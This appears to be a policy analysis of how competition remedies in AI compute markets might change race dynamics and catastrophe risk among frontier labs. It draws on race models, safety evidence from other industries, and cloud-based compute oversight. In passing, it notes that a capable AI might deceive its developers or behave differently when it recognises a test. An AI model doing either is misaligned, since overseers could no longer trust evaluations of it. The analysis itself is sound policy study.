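*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a very simple race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is 1 if losing is as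 bad as a disaster and 0 if the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level. The cost is a greater chance of disaster, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

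s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

With n teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 67 percent with three. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams gamble on low safety, while strong teams don't need to, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. This requires capability to matter much more than cutting corners, which corresponds to a high μ. With an enmity of 0.5, six teams are safer than three only if μ is above about 5, where the risk with three teams is already below 2 percent. The result therefore offers little reassurance about races that are already dangerous.

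If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A remedy that narrows this lead could therefore make the leader less careful, even if it adds no competitor. Separation might do this if it took away the leading lab's privileged access to compute.

The formula for uninformed teams depends on e × n, so halving enmity (e) exactly offsets doubling the number of teams (n). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied one way to reduce enmity: having every developer promise to give away a share τ of any enormous profits. If the labs consider those donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the promise multiplies e by (1 − τ)/(1 − 0.4τ). A pledge of 62.5 percent would then halve e. The competition remedies for compute include no such pledge, but some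 would affect how much a winner could keep.

### Dividing the same chips among more labs

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong's teams do not have to use resources on either. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if the firm reaches AGI.

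Suppose an industry has 6 million chips. Three labs could have 2 million each, or six labs could have 1 million each. In the model, the six labs together put more of the chips into speed than the three labs would, which leaves fewer for safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A common assumption in race models is that a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With n equally fast labs, a lab that becomes 1 percent faster then raises its chance of winning by about 1 − 1/n percent, which is 0.5 percent with two labs and 0.83 percent with six. The gain is smaller with two labs because each already has a larger share and so has less to take from its rivals.

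The model also has a critical market size above which firms expect to lose but race anyway. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the conditions under which firms race despite expecting to lose the "suicide region".

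Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In markets below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because firms spend some of the extra resources on protecting something they value, but in larger markets it makes AGI more dangerous. Cheaper chips could therefore help when there are few labs and do harm when there are many. The critical size depends on the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, and an authority cannot infer either from market shares.

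This model fits a neutrality duty best, because such a duty shares out existing chips without adding any. The model predicts that the race would become faster and riskier if the duty created new frontier labs. Dziuda suggests nearly the opposite policy of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But in the model, an added competitor can reduce the risk if it is a cautious public developer.

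### Why each lab counts only part of the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between developing more capable models and serving customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before its models reach each level of capability.

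The key quantity is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A small hazard is roughly equal to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose three labs each cause a third of the hazard. If one lab slows down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, but it bears the whole cost of its own delay. Gan sets that cost at 0.25 percent a month, the rate at which labs discount later income. A lab acting alone will therefore accept a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent.

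The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. With N labs, a lab slows down only if the value of a month is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For three labs, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the 0.75 percent. The total is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the 0.25 percent at which the labs would stop if a common rule bound all of them.

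| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, head start half as useful | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

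The row for three racing labs is an assumption rather than a forecast, because Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. No value of κ reproduces the assumed race if that full-speed probability is below about 12 percent or the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

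The benefit of delay also depends on what labs learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. The best common rule in the table is almost a pause, which would be hard to maintain for years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

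Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If a single lab cut its research to the level in that rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since competitors in their model should slow down when one firm credibly promises to be careful. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and in the main case rivals do not respond to a small slowdown by one lab.

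### From three labs to six

If a remedy doubled the number of frontier labs from three to six, Gan's formula would give a hurdle of 14.0 percent a month. The share π falls to one-third, because more labs now have something to lose besides the prize, but each lab has five rivals to beat instead of two:

6 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 5 × 1/3 = 14.0

Four labs already spend as much as they can on research, so six would too. The takeoff period would still last about 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

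That calculation assumes that six labs moving at a given speed are no more dangerous in total than three. Gan also considers the case in which each additional lab brings its own danger. Each lab then counts the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle for six labs is

3 × 0.25 + 3 × 7.5 × 5/6 × 1/3 = 7.0

This is lower than the 8.3 percent for three labs, so each lab would race less hard. Interpolation between Gan's other results suggests that each would spend about 27 percent of its compute on research instead of 50. But six labs would be taking risks instead of three, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 89 percent. Gan checked this version for at most five labs, so the figure for six is an extrapolation.

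| Model and assumptions | Risk with three labs | Risk with six labs |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information, μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 63% | 76% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gan, same total danger at a given speed | 75% | 81% |
| Gan, each lab adds its own danger | 75% | about 89% |

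The direction of each change is more informative than the levels, which come from chosen inputs. In four of the five rows, danger rises with the number of labs. Gan's first row probably understates the change, because labs there cannot spend more than 95 percent of their compute on research. At that limit they have no compute left for customers, which no real company would accept.

Both of Gan's versions also give every new lab as much compute as the existing labs have. An authority can't do that by changing who owns a data centre. A more realistic model of separation or a neutrality duty would divide the same chips among more labs, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors do.

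### Making it less valuable to be first

In Gan's main case, removing the contest for the prize would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, even with three separate labs. That is most of what a common rule would achieve. The contest explains 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the effect of shared hazard, but only 39 percent if Gan removes it afterwards. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, so removing either one slows the race a great deal.

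Competition remedies can reduce how much a lab gains by being first if they make it easier for customers to switch to a better model that appears six months later. The cloud switching rules do little to help with this, because they mainly help customers move data and ordinary software. A rule that gave competing AI assistants equal access to Microsoft's office programs might do more, as might one that let customers take an assistant's memory of their preferences to another company. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than going from three labs to two.

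Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reached a compatible result by studying when companies release a product. Two companies can release an AI system now or test it and decide later. An early release wins a larger market share, but the system may be unsafe, and the company then pays for part of the harm. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe system is 55 percent, the company's liability equals one period's profit for the whole market, and testing would reveal any danger before the later date. Releasing early then has an expected cost of

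0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

in units of that profit. If both companies use essentially the same technology and the first to release gets 90 percent of the later market, the expected gain from being first is 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.18. Each company releases early whatever the other does, though both would earn more if they waited. If the first company gets only 60 percent, the gain is 0.045 and both wait.

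Similar technology makes the race more likely, because a company whose system works expects its rival's to work too and so gains more from releasing first. If the two technologies were unrelated in the example with the 90 percent share, that gain would fall to about 0.08. Each company would then wait if it expected the other to wait, but release early if it feared the other would. Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers more compute, partly because they might try different methods. An independent cloud would not have that benefit if it rented chips to more companies that copied the leading labs' methods.

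In Choi and colleagues' model, competition can also make companies too slow. If tests are unreliable and the technologies are similar, each company may wait for the other to release its system and reveal whether it is safe. But in the model, waiting is generally best for society when a catastrophe would do enough damage, so this delay matters less for the most dangerous systems.

The most surprising result in Gan's model is that labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their discoveries about capability immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also speeds up all the others, so it has to take account of all the danger it adds. This result is relevant to remedies that force companies to share technology, such as the 1956 decree that opened AT&T's patents. It offers little support for partial sharing, since a lab that publishes six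 months late keeps a six-month lead, and a lab can speed up again on research it keeps private. Foreign competitors could also read the publications.

### Cheaper compute

The chip remedies would leave labs free to spend their savings on either speed or safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied that choice. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance (p) and safety (s):

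p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and α and β measure how quickly each use produces results. A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster.

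If a lab multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, increasing both by the same factor makes the lab less safe. Jensen and colleagues found that, in that case, identical labs become safer when compute gets more expensive. When θ is less than α/β, both results reverse.

Suppose that cheaper chips let a lab buy a third more compute, as in the earlier example, and that the lab divides its compute as before. Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the lab start with a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 3 to 1. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 3 × (4/3)^(−0.25) = 2.79 to 1, or a 73.6 percent chance. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 76.3 percent. The change is small either way, and its direction depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness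 improved at similar rates as language models grew. That is mildly encouraging about cheap compute, but training a chatbot to avoid rude or harmful answers is much easier than making a very capable system safe when it might deceive its developers.

The model also applies to separation, because an AI team that gets chips at cost from its own company has something like a subsidy that its rivals lack. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured lab can be careful without losing the race. This result assumes that the lab cares only about winning, and not about getting powerful AI sooner for its own sake. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. Separation could therefore remove a reason to be careful if Google's chips give Gemini's team an overwhelming advantage, but it might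 reduce the risk if the advantage is moderate.

A subsidy's effect on safety depends on which lab receives it. Subsidizing a lab that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do often improves safety. If the lab is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy can make safety worse, because a less cautious rival may cut corners to keep up. These results come from computer calculations at many chosen values, not from a general proof. The model also fixes the number of labs, so it can't show whether cheap compute would bring in new ones.

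### People playing a development race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

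The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or half that after a tie. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 participants.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was imitation. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would next play unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just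 played unsafe.

Falling behind had a less certain effect. After a round in which both participants played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's title implies.

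Every race had two players, so the experiment does not test whether more competitors make people less careful. Players also endangered only themselves when they took risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The study is more useful for predicting how the gap between competitors affects their caution. If losing players take more risks, a neutrality duty that gave a trailing lab fair access to chips might make that lab more careful. But it might also make the leading lab less careful, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more risks as its advantage shrinks. An authority considering such a duty would therefore need to know which lab posed the greater danger.

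### How well the assumptions fit

Several of these models treat labs as identical, but a startup with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would not affect a race as much as a second OpenAI would. Gan's formula for the prize gives a rough estimate of the difference. A newcomer that arrives two years after three evenly matched leaders has about a 5 percent chance of winning and lowers each leader's chance only from 33 to 32 percent. One that arrives three months after them has about a 21 percent chance. Separation would therefore add little pressure unless independent clouds helped some entrants get close to the frontier.

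The total amount of compute is not fixed either. It roughly tripled in 2025, so a lab can grow without taking chips from another. A fixed pool describes a shortage of a few months better than it describes a decade, because over a few months the supply depends on chips that manufacturers have already made, and a duty to share them does take compute from someone.

The models also mostly leave out customers who would pay for safety. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is. More competition for business customers could therefore reward a lab for making its model reliable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to spend on preventing many kinds of accident, because customers notice the failures. But it finds that AI companies neglect research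 on rare catastrophes. A business customer can reject a model that makes mistakes in the company's accounts, but has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to harm the world.

Foreign labs would weaken the effect of adding a few American ones. If five Chinese labs are already racing three American ones, adding three more American labs raises the risk from 88 to 91 percent in the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Without the Chinese labs, the same addition raises it from 67 to 83 percent. Foreign labs would also weaken an American rule on speed, because they could continue at full pace.

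Regulation could change the outcome without changing the number of labs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, well-designed liability discourages unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. A company would pay nothing after extinction, but the same failure might instead cause a smaller disaster that it would survive and have to pay for. In Gan's model, safety audits without a limit on speed, as in the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the labs. Even if every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would be 53.6 percent if they raced and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

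*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) suggests that not every race needs a regulator. It models developers who copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the finish is close. If the chance of a setback is above 78 percent, developers choose safety without being told to. If it is below 33 percent, they do better on average by taking the risk. It is only between those values that they race even though they would all be better off being careful. When the finish is far away, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads. An antitrust remedy could therefore be harmless if powerful AI is decades away but dangerous if it is two years away.

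### When competitors agree to slow down

In Gan's model, adding a lab would not make the others speed up if all labs were bound by the same rule, because the rule sets how much of its compute each lab may spend on capability research. An authority could then add competitors with less fear of a race. But if the labs wrote the rule themselves, competition law might block it, because the law normally treats an agreement between rivals to hold back as harmful to customers.

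Gan points to American guidance on joint research ventures and technical standards. The Justice Department judges those that qualify under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan would separate agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The line is not always clear, because slower research also delays better products. Labs that followed the rule would use more of their chips to serve customers, who would get more of today's AI but wait longer for the next version. The model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall or whether an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

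An agreement would also need monitoring. Labs would keep their relative positions if they all slowed down equally, but a lab that secretly sped up would gain a head start.

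## What happened to safety in other industries when competition rose

Nobody has tested these race models on frontier labs, and no authority has yet broken up an AI compute market. The closest evidence comes from industries where ownership or competition changed and researchers measured safety or quality. American nuclear reactors seem to have stayed at least as safe after their owners began to compete. Vehicle inspections and corporate credit ratings got worse with more competition, and the evidence on banks is mixed.

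### Reactors that changed owners

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned America's reactors, and regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. The sales were a form of structural separation because they split the reactors from the utilities that delivered the electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

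Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe.

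The sold reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*) associate deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so each day offline costs the owner a lot of income. Hausman suggests that this gave the new owners a reason to maintain their plants well, whereas utilities could pass many costs on to customers. The explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. It might not hold under weaker rules, or for a plant that is about to close.

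Some separate evidence suggests that scrutiny improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review. This is a correlation, although it persisted after many statistical controls.

The sales did not increase the number of reactor operators. Davis and Wolfram report that ownership became more concentrated, and that the three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. The case is therefore a better precedent for separating Google's cloud from Gemini than for adding three new frontier labs.

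### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

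Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries. Fitch's average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006 in real estate, compared with 12 to 15 percent in transport. They found that Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When they followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances, the estimate was one in nine.

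The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment") grades when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well under strong competition as under weak competition, so it is unlikely that Fitch had just grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict.

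Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that an agency gives accurate ratings to protect its future profits, and a new rival reduces those profits. An agency can also be wrong for years before anyone finds out, because many bonds take a decade or more to mature.

Other rating markets produced the opposite result. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found insurance company ratings improved when S&P began to compete with the only existing agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that competition weakened the tendency to inflate governments' ratings. Competition also seems to improve stock analysts' forecasts. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and everyone soon learns whether a forecast was right.

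### Vehicle inspections

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price set by the state, so they cannot compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent, which amounts to passing one more car out of every hundred that should fail. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby.

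New stations responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones did. But new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, and by the study's estimates they became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each town. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compared 13 local markets where the government let in an additional company with markets that had no new entrant. It followed individual cars at least ten years old, so a change in the mix of cars could not explain the results. The emissions pass rate at existing stations rose from about 90 to 95 percent, so they rejected half as many cars. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent.

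The effect was strongest where a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition. If the same pattern held for frontier AI, which already has several competing labs, another lab might change behaviour only slightly.

Inspection stations resemble companies that audit AI models more than companies that build them. Carmakers are more like AI labs, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found carmakers cheated more on emissions when competition was stronger.

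### Banks

Governments insure bank deposits, so most depositors have little reason to ask how risky their bank is. For decades the price of this insurance in the US did not depend on risk either, which let banks gamble partly at the insurer's expense. Even so, few American banks got into serious trouble before the 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposed that limits on competition had made bank licences valuable, which gave banks a lot to lose by failing, and that as competition grew, licences lost value and banks took more risk. Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, and found that those with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default.

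*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) isolated changes in the competition that individual banks faced. It also found that more competition reduced banks' profits and the value of their licences, and pushed them into riskier services. But competition could also make banks safer by lowering interest rates on loans, since borrowers who owe less interest are less likely to default.

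The evidence on banking as a whole favours neither the view that competition makes banks more stable nor the view that it makes them less stable. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, rechecked that work and added 35 studies, for a total of 1,360 estimates. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if more competition is associated with more stability. The average was between −0.001 and −0.009, depending on the weighting, and economists would call even a correlation of 0.07 small.

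Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. *Bank competition and stability* found that competition increases risk-taking more in countries with generous deposit insurance and strict limits on what banks may do. The link between banks' market power and their soundness was almost twice as strong as on average in a scenario meant to resemble the years after the 2008 crisis.

### The conditions that mattered

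The outcomes seem to depend less on the number of competitors than on who gets hurt, who is checking and what customers pay for.

| Industry | Who bears the harm | Outside inspector | What paying customers want | Effect of one failure on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | The owner in an outage, mostly the public in a disaster | Can shut a plant | A steady supply of electricity | Tighter rules or closure for all |
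| Corporate bond ratings | Investors | Little supervision in the years studied | A high rating | Small |
| Emissions tests | Everyone who breathes the air | Can withdraw a licence, but misses much cheating | A pass | They gain customers |
| Banking | Shareholders, then the deposit insurer | Strong, but varies by country | Cheap loans and insured deposits | Losses can spread |

The Chilean stations also became more lenient about mechanical safety, by about as much as they did about emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and repair them, or drive more carefully, even if the car passed inspection. Drivers have no such reason to repair a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Business customers notice a model's everyday mistakes, but they may lose nothing if it helps someone attack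 a third party.

Chile sent officials to car inspection stations every week without warning, but the stations still passed too many cars. In New York, competition between stations had little effect on pass rates where cheating was harder. Mechanics could pass a faulty car by erasing its stored error codes, but this left some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks in cars built before 2001 and only one in newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. A test that is hard to fake may therefore prevent more false passes than frequent visits do.

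Nuclear regulators can count fires and emergency shutdowns, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI models. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. If labs choose and pay their own safety auditors, the auditors will have much the same incentives as credit rating agencies. For vehicle inspections, Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area a single inspection company or assigning each driver to a station. A government could similarly assign auditors to labs while still letting the labs compete with each other.

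The same problem could arise in cloud computing. If the law relied on cloud companies to check what labs were doing, a lab could move to whichever company checked the least, and easier switching would help it do so.

AI customers want accurate answers but dislike refusals, so a lab might win business by making its model less cautious. Competition would then improve reliability while weakening the safeguards that protect other people. A newcomer without an established reputation would be the most tempted to do this, if it behaved like New York's new stations in crowded neighbourhoods.

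After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants, because another accident anywhere could have threatened them all. Frontier labs might have a similar interest if they expected governments to halt all training after a disaster. But each would also hope to profit from being first, and more labs would make it harder for them to police each other. If they instead expected a government to punish only the lab responsible, the others could gain its customers.

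The nuclear, rating and banking studies also suggest that companies are more careful when they have large future profits to protect. Competing reactor owners kept large profits because their running costs were far below those of fossil fuel plants. Cheaper compute could likewise give labs more to lose, but adding similar labs would probably reduce their profits. A remedy that did both could make labs more or less careful.

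### Harms that have never happened

Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster, because nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, estimates from 216 accidents and incidents that the world's 388 operating reactors had a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. At that rate, 50 reactors would have a 0.6 to 1.5 percent chance of such an accident in a decade. If the American sales had doubled the danger, the chance would still have been at most about 3 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the sales had made one more likely.

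The problem is worse for AI, because small failures may not predict large ones well. A lab could make its models more reliable every year while making them more capable of causing a catastrophe. The reactors in Hausman's study kept roughly the same design and power after the sales, so their record of small incidents is easier to interpret.

The experience of reactor owners, garages and rating agencies is a reasonable guide to how carefully AI labs would run and test existing models under more competition. It is a poor guide to how fast labs would develop the next models, because reactor owners were not racing to build a much more powerful reactor, and neither garages nor rating agencies expected the first of them to reach some technical goal to take most of the market.

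## Judging the effect on government oversight that works through compute

A shared rule on the pace of AI research would slow the race only if someone could check that every lab obeyed it. Labs can copy code and hide ideas, but chips are harder to hide because they come from very few factories, the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them at once, and running them takes a great deal of electricity. A competition remedy that moves chips to new owners therefore changes whom a government has to inspect and which companies can help with inspections.

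### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies do much of this checking, just as banks have to identify their customers, keep records and act against money laundering. A cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check that large customers were doing what they said, and cut off those that broke the rules. Few cloud companies are big enough to host a frontier lab, and most of their customers use too little compute to be a concern. The paper estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days.

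A cloud company can notice a run of that size without reading the customer's code. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented, figures it already has for billing, to get the most computing the customer could have done. Data traffic between the machines helps show whether the customer is training a model or answering users' questions. But without access to the code or data, the company can't tell what a model learned from or whether the lab tested it for dangerous abilities. Secure areas built into newer chips might eventually let a lab prove such things without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this in 2024.

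The race model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes a common rule that limits capability research but leaves safety research alone. This rule is hard to apply because, as Gan accepts, the two are hard to tell apart, and legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Tech Policy Press adds that a lab can improve a finished model with further training that uses little compute. The size of a training run is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though a large run is still a good reason to examine the model more closely.

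A government might also want evidence that doesn't depend on the cloud company's word. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip and almost always detected forbidden training, even when the operator disguised it. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone set only a weak limit on how much computation a determined operator can hide.

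### What became of the proposals

Heim and colleagues built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order covered large computing clusters, large training runs and foreign customers of American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the cloud companies' duties to American customers and add checks and cutoffs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

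| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Owners report very large clusters | The 2023 order required this, and the repeal ended it |
| Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024, which was still a proposal when Biden left office |
| Cloud companies check American labs | Congress has not adopted it |
| Cloud companies cut off labs that break safety rules | Congress has not adopted it |

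Parts of the plan survived in export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it gave cloud companies a warning sign to look for when training models for American subsidiaries of foreign firms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made customer checks a condition of some chip export licences and required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

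A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, roughly an eightieth of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's compute between them. Data centres that already provide this much have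 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

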